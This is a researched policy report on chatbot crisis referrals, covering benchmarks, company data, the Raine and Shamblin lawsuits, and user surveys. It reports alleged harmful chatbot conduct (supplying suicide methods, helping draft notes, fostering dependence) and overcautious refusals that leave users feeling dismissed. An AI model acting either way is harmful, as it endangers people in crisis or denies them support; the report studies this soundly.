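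Rein and colleagues conclude that the filter reacted to agitation instead of danger. That may be right, but the paper also sorts the conversations by stage, and those results complicate the conclusion. Conversations in which the user was planning some kind of harm came back blank 17.8% of the time, compared with 2.4% for those in which the user was only thinking about it. Either way, a test that rewarded refusal would have given these blank replies the highest score. In an app with a separate classifier, a user could see a crisis banner above an empty reply, and the operator would record a referral.

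### Which product to test

Rein and colleagues point out that Fable 5's blank replies might not appear in Anthropic's own app, because the filter could belong to the service they used to reach the model. Researchers who use only the developer interface will also miss the banners that Transluce found in the apps. K-Bench has this limitation, and Vowels and colleagues acknowledge that a finished product may add memory, moderation, local resources or a way to reach a human.

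A company that builds a companion app on another developer's model does not automatically get the banner from that developer's own app. It also writes its own instructions for the model, which can greatly change the results. Vowels and colleagues tested 61 pairs of configurations that differed only in whether the model had been told to act therapeutically. These instructions improved the handling of risk in 24 pairs and made it worse in 37. IBM's small Granite model gained 17.9 points out of 100, while one version of Nvidia's Nemotron lost 6.1. Giving models more time to reason raised the score in 9 comparisons and lowered it in 21.

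If well-meant instructions can have such different effects, instructions to play a devoted romantic partner could too. A regulator therefore can't rely on a developer's good test score to judge an app that someone else built on the same model. The test would have to cover the finished app, including its persona, memory and banner. The operator that must report the referral count would be the natural party to arrange it.

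Much of the testing so far has been on general-purpose models from large developers. According to Moen, a published test of 29 specialized mental health chatbots found that none met a full standard for responding to a crisis. Smaller operators may also have less money to fix problems found in testing.

### Why the tests disagree

Taken alone, the study of ten models with VERA-MH suggests that chatbots are very bad at guiding people to human care, while K-Bench alone suggests that the best ones handle risk almost perfectly. GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (2026) describes another audit, of 810 simulated conversations, in which chatbots frequently amplified users' psychological vulnerabilities. In DistressBench, the median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding dangerous suggestions.

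These results do not necessarily conflict, because the tests measure different things. A chatbot can amplify someone's despair without making a dangerous suggestion. It can also ask excellent questions about risk, which K-Bench rewards, without ever recommending a therapist. Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined-risk score in K-Bench, 96.1, but its 69.4% in DistressBench put it in the lower half of the 25 models. The blank replies explain part of the gap, since its DistressBench score rises to 75.3% without them. Differences between the two rubrics probably explain most of the rest. A regulator who required a minimum score would in effect be choosing which rubric's definition of good care to enforce.

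The rubrics also assume that referrals help. DistressBench gives points for naming the right crisis service because clinicians consider it good practice, but trials have not shown how much an automated referral helps the person who receives it. The test can therefore show whether a chatbot meets the clinicians' standard, but not whether that standard is right. When Rein and colleagues showed models their own replies next to replies that met a criterion the models had missed, the models usually preferred their own. When the missing item was a resource, 39.4% of the models' written explanations defended leaving it out. Models may simply favor the kind of reply they tend to write, but the researchers say their experiment can't determine whether the models or the criteria are clinically correct.

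Even the clinicians' overall opinion of a reply was only loosely related to its score. Replies that a clinician would have sent met 66.5% of the criteria on average, compared with 58.2% for replies the clinician would not have sent. The clinicians hardly agreed on which replies to send, so this is weak evidence for or against a link between score and opinion.

Simulated users may also differ from real people in crisis. Vowels and colleagues found that their artificial patients' language closely resembled that of 50 real people who had talked to a mental health chatbot called Amanda. But the studies those people took part in had excluded anyone at risk, so the comparison doesn't show whether simulated patients in danger resemble real ones. Transluce made its simulated users more realistic with anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT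 and Claude. The tests measure the quality of the process in much more detail than a referral count does, but like the count, they can't show whether a real person called a hotline, hung up after a long wait or was alive a year later.

Test results also go out of date quickly. Rein and colleagues graded DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus in July 2026. When they tried to run a follow-up experiment for the October paper, the service they used no longer offered any of the three. Claude Fable 5.1 scored slightly higher than Fable 5, apparently because it returned fewer blank responses. In the conversations that both versions answered, Fable 5.1 did slightly worse.

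## Company data and court records on referrals in real use

Operators hold records of real people in distress, which simulated tests cannot provide. OpenAI has used its records to estimate how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have described their safeguards and published test scores. None of these figures shows how many referrals a company issued or what share of users in danger received one.

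The most specific referral number for a real user comes from a lawsuit. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine, the teenager Adam's Law is named after, toward help more than 100 times before he died.

### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Tuquero (2025), a reporter for PolitiFact, applied that rate to the company's figure of 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people a week. If each of them received one referral a week, ChatGPT would issue about 62 million referrals a year worldwide. That total could come from the same 1.2 million people every week, or from 62 million people who each receive one referral.

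OpenAI made the estimate by searching real conversations for the warning signs described in its detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies. It called the result an initial analysis that might "change materially" as its definitions and methods improved. It also said in a footnote that its system has to tolerate some false positives.

OpenAI did not publish the error rates behind the estimate or say whether it had corrected for them, and the correction could be large. Suppose 0.15% is the share of users that OpenAI's system flagged, with no correction. If the system were as accurate as System A in the earlier example, the true share would be about 0.06%, or 450,000 people a week. If it had no false positives but flagged only 30% of the people it was meant to flag, the true share would be 0.5%, or 4 million people a week.

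The estimate also isn't quite a base rate, because it covers people who typed something explicit. That leaves out people who hid their plans and may include some who were writing fiction. Other figures for "mental health use" are much higher because they measure something broader. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* cites a panel of people aged 13 to 21 in which 13.1% had consulted generative AI for mental health advice. Most mental health use looks like everyday emotional conversation, according to epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), a summary of a study in *JAMA Network Open*.

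OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) did not update the percentage. It reported more than 900 million weekly users and announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT could notify if the user seemed to need support. Such a notice, like one to a child's parent, would not count as a crisis referral.

### Test scores and real traffic

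OpenAI's October 2025 post also reports that, in real use, ChatGPT replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of the company's standard became 65% less common after it updated the model and added safeguards. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so the share of such replies could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, for example, or from 1% to 0.35%.

OpenAI also tested the updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model met the company's standard 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% doesn't mean that about 108,000 of the 1.2 million users get a bad reply each week, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong and warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The score also depends on the test. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the same update raised the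 score for self-harm intent from 87.4% to 93.3%.

Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users*, published in December 2025, gives a similar account of its chatbot, Claude. It describes a classifier that scans conversations in the Claude app and triggers a banner with crisis services for the user's country. The contact details come from ThroughLine, a company that maintains a verified network of services in more than 170 countries, so wrong or outdated numbers should be less common.

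The classifier looks for possible suicidal ideation and for fictional scenarios centered on suicide or self-harm, so Anthropic deliberately shows some banners to novelists. This is reasonable, because people can use a story to talk about their own plans. But a high count from Anthropic would partly reflect the decision to include fiction. An operator that left fiction out could report fewer referrals without missing anyone who spoke openly about suicide.

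Anthropic's banner may also offer a digital safety plan in addition to a phone number, according to the company's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. A safety plan is a short personal plan for getting through moments of suicidal thinking. Such plans were part of the extra help that Miller and colleagues studied in emergency departments. A referral count would not distinguish a user who completed a plan from one who closed the banner.

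The table lists the main published figures. The scores for Claude are for Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's leading models at the time.

| Figure | Source of the conversations | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | Real ChatGPT use in a week | Users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent |
| 65% reduction | Real ChatGPT use | Fall in the rate of replies below OpenAI's standard |
| 91% | Difficult test conversations | GPT-5 replies that met OpenAI's standard |
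| 98.6% | Artificial single messages with clear risk | Appropriate replies from Claude |
| 86% | Artificial multi-turn conversations | Scenarios that Claude handled appropriately |
| 91% | Real conversations that an older Claude model began | Appropriate replies when the newer model took over |

Only the first two rows describe what happened to users. For the last row, Anthropic took conversations that users had shared through its feedback button and had a newer model continue them from partway through. This tests whether the newer model can recover from an older one's mistakes, but not how often conversations go wrong.

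Claude's scores don't measure the banner either. Anthropic graded the model's replies, and it ran the tests without the standing instructions that Claude receives in the app. It also reported that Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests about suicide and self-harm. That isn't the false-positive rate for referrals, because the classifier can put a banner beside Claude's full answer to a student's harmless question.

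### What the companies have not disclosed

None of these documents includes the number of referrals issued, the share of at-risk users who received one, the share of referrals that were mistaken, or the number of users who clicked on a banner or reached a counselor. The counts due in 2027 may be the first referral totals either company makes public.

A company could easily produce some of the missing figures by logging each banner it shows and each click on a link. Completed contacts are harder to count, because a user may see the crisis service's number on a laptop and call from a phone an hour later. The service would know about the call but might not know that a chatbot had prompted it.

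OpenAI has acknowledged errors in real use without saying how common they are. In *Helping people when they need it most*, the company wrote that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was. It also wanted the model to remember suicidal intent from one conversation when the user began another. Its May 2026 update introduced "safety summaries", which give the model relevant earlier context. ChatGPT could now refer someone because of something they wrote in a previous conversation, so a reviewer who read only the latest one might wrongly call the referral a mistake.

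*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports the closest figure to a referral rate in real conversations. In the chat logs studied, chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of the cases in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. That figure includes referrals to outside resources, so the rate for referrals alone can't be higher and is probably lower. The study concerned delusional spirals, so the figure may not apply to most users.

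A newer dataset, MHUsage, describes how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. Transluce released it in August 2026 along with its tests. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, not the conversations themselves. The patterns help show whether test conversations resemble real ones, but not how often the apps refer real users or whether those users follow the advice.

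Privacy is a good reason not to publish suicidal people's conversations, but it doesn't rule out publishing totals. In a pilot project, Anthropic let outside researchers query a system that analyzed Claude conversations, without showing them the conversations. The project did not examine referrals, but a company that can answer such questions for outsiders could presumably find out how often its banner appears and estimate how often it should.

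### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and later confided in it. By March 2025 he was spending about four hours a day on it, according to his family's complaint. He died by suicide in April 2025, at 16.

His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods and offered to help him write a suicide note. Court records that Tuquero quotes also include an exchange in which the son said he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT advised against it and replied, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

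In its answer to the complaint on November 25, 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said that Raine had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used it. ChatGPT had directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times", according to the filing as quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the complaint quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context.

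The words "and trusted individuals" matter because advice to talk to a parent or a friend is not a crisis referral. The number OpenAI would have to report for Raine under a law like California's could therefore be well below 100. A *Washington Post* article from December 2025, which Currier (2025) excerpted on a blog, reported 74 suicide warnings, based on an analysis the family's lawyers shared. One possible reason this figure is lower than OpenAI's total is that the total includes advice to turn to people Raine knew.

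According to the same filing, Raine told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted, and that they had ignored him. If so, each time ChatGPT told him to talk to someone he trusted, it would have been suggesting something he believed had already failed, but OpenAI's total would still have gone up by one.

The family's lawyer, J. Eli Wade-Scott, called it disingenuous for OpenAI to shift liability, and said that ChatGPT had given Raine instructions and encouraged him on the night he died. This allegation and OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT directed Raine to help more than 100 times could both be true, since Transluce found that models can urge a user to seek support and supply harmful material in the same reply.

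Raine's case would also look like a success by the usual measures of a referral system. He was at risk and, according to OpenAI, the system referred him, so he belongs in group A and would raise both sensitivity and precision. Even a regulator with far better data than the laws require would need to read the conversation to see what the family is complaining about.

The Raine case shows that a chatbot can issue many referrals to a person who later dies by suicide, but not how often this happens. It also doesn't show that the referrals did nothing. Some may have delayed an attempt or led Raine to try to talk to someone, and nobody can know what he would have done without them.

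The Superior Court of California (2026) listed the lawsuit among the ChatGPT cases in a coordination order. *Case Update*, by Tech Justice Law, an organization involved in the litigation, explains that a San Francisco court will handle these cases together before trial. Judge Ethan P. Schulman approved the plaintiffs' leadership team of lawyers on August 4, 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). At that early stage, the allegations and OpenAI's answer to them were still unproven.

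OpenAI gave the court Raine's full chat transcripts under seal. In December 2025 the company reported that the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed, and said it would follow the court's decision. If the court makes most of the transcripts public, outsiders could count the referrals themselves and read what came before and after each one.

More lawsuits have followed, including eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in a single week of October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). These cases may make more company records public, but the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, argues that researchers can't rely on litigation for the data they need.

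### Zane Shamblin and Sophie Rottenberg

Zane Shamblin, a Texas college student, also began by asking ChatGPT for help with homework. His family says that his casual exchanges with the chatbot became intense and emotional after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and that the two eventually told each other "I love you". He died by suicide in July 2025, at 23. His family's lawsuit was pending when Tuquero described it in December 2025.

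If the family's description is right, a referral late in this relationship would have reached Shamblin in very different circumstances from one during a conversation about coursework. A user who feels loved by a chatbot may be more willing to take its advice, or may see no reason to call a stranger while the chatbot is still there. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media favors the second view, though this is an expert's judgment rather than a finding. Torney told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline while continuing the conversation "doesn't interrupt harmful engagement and overdependence".

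Sophie Rottenberg's death at 29 is known mainly through her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, who wrote about it in *The New York Times* in August 2025. Rottenberg had confided for months in a version of ChatGPT that acted as a therapist called Harry. By Reiley's account, much of Harry's advice was sound. It recommended professional help and suggested that Rottenberg make a list of emergency contacts. But Rottenberg also asked it to help improve the note she left for her parents.

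Reiley complained that the chatbot made it easier for her daughter, Rottenberg, to hide how ill she was, and that it alerted nobody who could have intervened. She did not claim that it killed Rottenberg. More referrals would not have addressed her complaint. A human therapist can sometimes break confidentiality to protect a patient, but OpenAI told users in 2025 that it did not report self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for their privacy. The trusted contact feature that OpenAI announced in 2026 is closer to what Reiley wanted, at least for users who choose someone in advance.

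Many users would object to a chatbot that reported them without permission. Fear of the police already keeps some people from calling crisis lines, and Rottenberg might have told Harry less if she had expected it to alert someone. Reiley's account can't show whether the chance of an alert would have justified that loss of openness.

### Who appears in court

These cases are a poor sample of what happens when chatbots refer people in danger, and they make chatbots look worse than they are. Someone who saw a banner, called 988 and recovered has no reason to sue, and the operator may never learn about the call. Lawyers also tend to take cases with damaging messages, and the public mostly sees excerpts that one side chose.

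Other kinds of selection make chatbots look better. A family may never unlock a dead relative's phone, or may decide not to publish the conversations it finds. A chatbot that missed every sign of danger may leave a dull transcript that no lawyer would build a case on. Known referral numbers are probably skewed upward too, because a company has a reason to announce that its chatbot referred someone more than 100 times, but not that it never did.

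A rough calculation suggests that the number of lawsuits is weak evidence of whether a chatbot raises or lowers the suicide rate. Worldwide, about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised or lowered the rate by 1%, about 700 more or fewer users would die. The number of lawsuits could be much the same either way, because families would not sue over deaths the chatbot prevented, and most families of the people whose deaths it contributed to might never connect the death with a chatbot.

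Some users credit chatbots with helping them. In a survey by Sentio, *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support*, 63% of people who used language models for mental health support said their mental health had improved, and 9% said they had encountered harmful or inappropriate responses. But the sample is probably skewed, because people who find a chatbot useful are more likely to keep using it and to answer questions about it, and nobody who died could take part. The questions also covered mental health in general, so a respondent could have been thinking of advice about a stressful job. The 63% therefore does not show how many suicidal users a chatbot helped or whether a referral played any part.

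## What users say about chatbot referrals

Most users whom a chatbot has referred to professional or crisis help think chatbots should make such referrals. They mainly complain about how chatbots do it, such as sending a standard message that ignores what the user wrote, repeating the same advice, or ending the conversation with the referral. Each needless or repeated referral adds to an operator's count, and some may make the user less willing to accept help. The evidence comes mostly from small groups of volunteers, so it is more useful for identifying problems than for estimating how common they are.

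### Accounts from people in distress

The December 2025 study *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. The researchers recruited them through the website and newsletter of the nonprofit Mental Health America. Each respondent described their most memorable experience, including why they turned to a chatbot, what they hoped to get from it and what they did afterward.

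After the conversation, 60% took a step that the researchers considered helpful: 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. Nobody reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one, and some said these recommendations made them feel dismissed.

This is weaker evidence against referrals than it looks, because only four of the 53 respondents described being actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot. Many of the others were upset about a conflict with someone close to them, and a helpline may not have been the obvious next step. The study also doesn't report how many respondents received a helpline number. Still, more than half had never tried a helpline in any crisis, so a chatbot that offers only a number is directing many of these people to something unfamiliar. One respondent calmed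 down with the chatbot's help and called their regular therapist in the morning, which is a good outcome that a referral count would not include.

For *It happened to be the perfect thing*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people in eight countries who had used chatbots for their mental health. They recruited through user forums, a London university and LinkedIn, and asked open questions such as what people liked and disliked. Most participants said safety messages had disrupted what otherwise felt like a refuge. An 18-year-old compared being turned away to having "lost your last chance to talk to people". Another participant told the chatbot she had already called her local crisis line and it hadn't helped, but the chatbot kept telling her to speak with a professional.

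Siddals and colleagues write that these rejections were the closest their participants came to reporting harm. But the interviews took place in early 2024, mostly with users of the chatbot Pi, and current models may respond differently to the same messages. The participants also tended to have milder conditions and good experiences with chatbots, so the study provides little evidence about people in immediate danger.

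For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals about chatbot refusals, many of which end with a referral, and then interviewed 16 of the respondents. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), professionals rated the refusals 4.07 on average and users rated them 3.64, so both groups were close to neutral. Respondents rated scenarios that the researchers took from news stories and Reddit, where bad experiences are overrepresented. Only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal while seeking support.

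The two groups combined rated the long-term effects of a refusal higher than the short-term ones (4.07 versus 3.49). One user, for example, was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help. An operator that asked him to rate the referral then would have recorded a failure. He later decided that ChatGPT "did the right thing". He also said he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center.

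### Surveys that ask about referrals directly

The most direct evidence comes from *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, November 2026), which surveyed 202 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All had used a chatbot for emotional support and had experienced recent mental health problems, and about half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

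A chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support to 178 respondents. Of these, 80.3% said that a chatbot should do this, 18.0% said it depends on the situation, and 1.7% said it should not. The paper's text gives the level of support as 97.9%, apparently because it leaves out the people who answered "it depends". The question doesn't separate giving a hotline number from advising someone to see a therapist, so support for hotline messages alone could be lower. Among respondents who had received generic or repetitive responses, 64.4% said a chatbot should not respond that way, and a standard hotline message can easily be both generic and repetitive.

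The survey also asked participants to rank six possible replies to a person who says they are thinking about killing themselves. They preferred acknowledging what the person said and then showing standard crisis resources over every other reply, including showing the resources immediately. Participants were split on connecting the person to a human right away, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

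People at higher risk were less keen on referral. The researchers scored each participant by comparing their average ranking of the three replies that led with resources or a human with their average ranking of the three that kept the conversation going. Scores can run from −3 to +3, and a positive score means the participant preferred the replies that led with resources or a human. The average score was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with some, and +0.07 among people with two or more markers of risk. The people most likely to need a referral were therefore roughly indifferent on average, rather than opposed. Their preferences don't show which reply would keep them safest.

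Participants' reasons for using a chatbot help explain the indifference. The most common was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62.4%), and 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One had a husband with Alzheimer's disease and nobody to look after him if the participant went into the hospital, a problem that a phone number does not solve.

Varadarajan and colleagues found no detectable link between how often a chatbot suggested professional or crisis support and whether the person reported contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). People whose chatbots suggested talking to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00). These are correlations in a single survey, and people with supportive friends may get that suggestion more often. If the link is real,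 though, a referral count leaves out the kind of suggestion people were more likely to follow.

Some users find referrals useful. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* describes a British poll in which 21% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health said they got useful information about managing suicidal thoughts, "including signposting to helplines". The Independent reports that the poll covered 2,000 people, 37% of whom had used a chatbot this way. The 21% is therefore about 155 people. It is not a success rate, because many of the other users probably never mentioned suicide to a chatbot. In the same poll, 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide.

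An Irish messaging helpline is also hearing from more young people referred by chatbots, according to Casey (2026) in *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*. They are more distressed and take longer to calm down. This is good evidence that some users follow referrals, which a reader might doubt from the American accounts alone. The young people may be more distressed because only those in serious trouble act on referrals, or because chatbots refer them late.

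### What a needless referral could cost

Most of the complaints in the interviews are about replies that give a hotline number instead of an answer, which takes away the support the user came for. These complaints are weak evidence against banners that appear beside an ordinary reply, because a banner takes only a moment to read and the user can carry on writing.

Feeling dismissed is the best-documented drawback. Tang and colleagues interviewed one user whose chatbot told him to see a doctor when he was chatting about how alcohol affects people as they age. He felt "infantilized" because he already knew that doctors exist. A professional in the same study said that giving someone only a crisis number could feel like "the AI is hanging up on them". None of the studies cited here followed users to find out whether the feeling lasts or makes them less likely to seek help later.

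An interrupted conversation matters most to people who have no other support. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 16.3% of respondents said AI was the only mental health support they used, and 70% of this group had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

Interruptions also affect people who hurt themselves without wanting to die. For *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, Ramirez, Barnas and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans aged 14 to 18 who had recently injured themselves, again recruited through Mental Health America. The study excluded anyone at severe risk of suicide. One participant said that AI therapy apps would refuse to continue when self-injury came up, "and sometimes I need to talk about it". Others resented adults who treated self-injury as a sign of suicidal intent. California and Washington require a referral for either self-injury or suicidal intent. Neither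 law requires the chatbot to end the conversation, but an operator could comply by having it do so.

**Learning to hide suicidal thoughts** could be the most dangerous effect of referrals, because a chatbot can't refer people who conceal their distress. Some evidence suggests that people react this way, but little of it involves both chatbots and suicide. Siddals and colleagues interviewed a man who began avoiding certain subjects after a chatbot flagged one of his messages, though they don't say what the message was about. One of the adolescents had lied on mental health questionnaires because these lumped self-injury together with suicidal thoughts. A therapist told Tang and colleagues that clients sometimes stop confiding in her after they disclose suicidal thoughts and she has to act on it. She can try to repair the relationship, but a chatbot may not be able to.

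Unnecessary referrals could plausibly push users to less careful chatbots, but the interviews contain only a weak example. One user switched from ChatGPT to Gemini after ChatGPT refused to discuss religious rituals. The refusals had nothing to do with suicide, and Gemini was not obviously less careful, since it was the overcautious chatbot in RAND's 2025 test. Regulators would need data on where users go after a referral to tell whether unnecessary referrals drive them to riskier apps, and no operator has published any.

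Users in these studies feared a **loss of privacy**, but none of the studies measured how often a referral actually exposed anyone. To decide whether to show a crisis banner, an operator has to infer something about a user's mental health, and its logs may then record that the user seemed suicidal. If the referral was a mistake, this sensitive record is also wrong. The state reports exclude personal information, but that doesn't limit what the operator keeps. One user told Tang and colleagues that after a refusal he was no longer sure what the company would do with what he had written. The adolescents worried more about privacy from people close to them, and some wanted a mental health app that could be disguised as something else. A crisis banner on a shared screen would instead make the subject visible to others.

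### Do people stop noticing repeated referrals?

The closest comparison is hospital software that may warn doctors of an allergy or a dangerous interaction when they prescribe a drug. Many of these warnings are irrelevant to the patient. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In a 2017 study of American primary care, Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit, a loss of attention known as alert fatigue.

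In the study by Ancker's team, the problem seems to have been that clinicians got too many alerts at once and too many repeats. The team did not find that clinicians gradually lost interest in a new alert. If chatbot users behave similarly, a banner would stay mostly effective if it appeared once a month, but would quickly become less effective if it appeared after every message.

Chatbot users may not respond to crisis banners the way clinicians respond to alerts. Clinicians see alerts about other people all day, while most chatbot users will rarely or never see a crisis banner. Clinicians are also trained to judge when an alert is wrong, so many of their overrides are correct decisions rather than lapses of attention. A person in crisis may ignore a banner out of hopelessness, even if they have seen few before. The comparison fits best for heavy users in lasting distress who receive many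 referrals, as OpenAI says Adam Raine did. No study has tested whether users pay less attention to a tenth banner than to the first.

It is also risky for an operator to respond to this worry by having its chatbot stop suggesting help once a user declines. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots responded almost identically to one another when a user first disclosed suicidal thoughts, but very differently after the user turned down help. Those that stopped suggesting outside help soonest tended to present themselves as the user's source of support. Newer versions persisted less than older ones. Nepal and colleagues suggest borrowing techniques from gatekeeper training, which teaches ordinary people to recognize someone at risk and persuade them to get help. A chatbot could then return to the subject without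 repeating the same message.

### The case for referring too readily

The argument for frequent referrals is that a banner interrupts most users only briefly, while someone may die if a crisis is missed. Nearly all the drawbacks above are either mild or poorly documented, and several come from badly written replies, which an operator can improve without making fewer referrals.

Samaritans, the British suicide prevention charity, seems to worry much more about missed crises than about excessive hotline messages. Its policy briefing, *AI Chatbots* (2026), warns that safeguards can weaken in long conversations and that chatbots may fail to recognize concealed suicidal thoughts. The charity's panel of people with lived experience feared that a chatbot might not grasp how urgent a situation was. The briefing takes no explicit position on hotline messages, but it does not complain that there are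 too many. Samaritans' page of public advice, *Using AI for emotional support*, also focuses on growing reliance on chatbots and on harmful advice.

Research on asking people about suicide gives little support to the fear that mentioning it could put the idea into someone's head, which is one possible objection to referring users readily. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2014, and none found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked about suicide. The questions came from people or questionnaires, so the studies don't directly test an automated banner. But they suggest that when a message is unclear, a chatbot could safely ask the user what they mean before deciding whether to refer them. Several of the users Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted chatbots to do this.

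### How likely must the risk be?

Both sides can be right about the costs and still disagree about when to refer, because the answer depends on the ratio between them. Let *p* be the probability that a particular user is at risk. A referral then has an expected benefit of *p* times the benefit of a needed referral, and an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a needless one. The benefit is larger when:

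*p* > cost of a needless referral / (cost of a needless referral + benefit of a needed one)

Take the same assumptions as in the earlier example of a trial, a 2% risk of an attempt that contact with a crisis service reduces by a quarter, and suppose that 10% of those who see a banner make contact. A needed banner then prevents 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.0005 attempts, or one attempt for every 2,000 people at risk who see it. Suppose also that preventing one attempt is worth showing 100,000 needless banners. At ten seconds each, those would take up about 12 days of people's time in total, so this is hardly an extravagant price. The threshold is:

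(1/100,000) / (1/100,000 + 1/2,000) = about 2%

The operator should show the banner even if only one in 51 users who write such a message is at risk. This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Kind of referral | Needless referrals worth one prevented attempt | Needed referrals per prevented attempt | Refer when the probability of risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banner, 10% uptake | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% |
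| Banner, 40% uptake | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% |
| Banner that users have learned to ignore, 1% uptake | 100,000 | 20,000 | 17% |
| Reply that ends the conversation, 10% uptake | 5,000 | 2,000 | 29% |

The last row assumes that ending a conversation is 20 times as bad for a user as showing a banner. Nobody has measured that ratio, and deciding how many needless banners are worth one prevented attempt is as much a moral judgment as an empirical one. But the calculation shows that the comparison between a moment and a life omits how rarely a needed referral saves a life. A referral does so only when the person acts on it and the contact prevents a death. If nobody acted on referrals, as in the ResourceBot study, and they did no other good, even a trivial burden on users would make them a net harm.

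At the thresholds for an effective banner, a system could be well designed even if most of its referrals were mistaken. System A, with a precision of 57%, might even refer too few users. Showing the banner to everyone would still be excessive under these assumptions, because the base rate among all users appears to be far below 2%.

Two operators with identical users and equally good classifiers could therefore have very different counts, and both could be acting sensibly. An operator that shows an unobtrusive banner should refer far more people than one whose chatbot ends the conversation. Ending the conversation can also hurt the users who really are at risk. If that harm outweighs the help they get from the hotline number, no threshold makes the referral worthwhile, and the operator needs to change how the chatbot responds.

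## How count-based reporting has gone wrong in other fields

An operator that can defend a wide range of thresholds can choose one based on the count it would have to publish. Nobody can observe this yet because the first counts are not due until 2027, but other fields have long used such numbers. The psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more officials rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it is meant to monitor (Campbell's law). The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control (Goodhart's law).

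Neither law helps to predict whether a count will come out too high or too low. That depends on who pays for which mistake.

### Banks that report too much

American banks must file a report with the government when they suspect that a customer is laundering money. The government can fine a bank for failing to report, but not for reporting an innocent customer. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modeled what happens as the fines grow:

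1. A transaction has some chance of being money laundering.
2. The bank can pay to examine it, and gets a signal that is usually right.
3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which costs staff time. The report is too short to convey exactly how suspicious the bank is.
4. The government sees whether there is a report and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government proves laundering in a transaction that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

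The bank can never be sure that a transaction is innocent. If one looks innocent and the bank doesn't report it, the expected cost to the bank is:

chance that it is laundering anyway × chance that the government finds out × fine

When this exceeds the cost of filing, the bank reports every transaction.

Suppose that 5% of transactions are laundering and that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. Then 14% of transactions look suspicious, and about a third of those are laundering. Of the transactions that look innocent, 0.6% are laundering. If filing a report costs $100 and the government uncovers the truth about 1% of unreported transactions, the bank will report only the suspicious ones as long as the fine is below about $1.7 million. With a larger fine, the bank reports every transaction. Only 5% of its reports then concern laundering, so they help the government no more than picking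 transactions at random would.

A fine can also be too small. If examining a transaction costs $10, the fine in this example must be at least about $53,000 to make the bank examine transactions and report the suspicious ones. In the model, prosecutions therefore rise with the fine at first, then fall back to the level expected without any reports. At that point, society is worse off than with no fines, because the banks have also paid to examine transactions and file reports.

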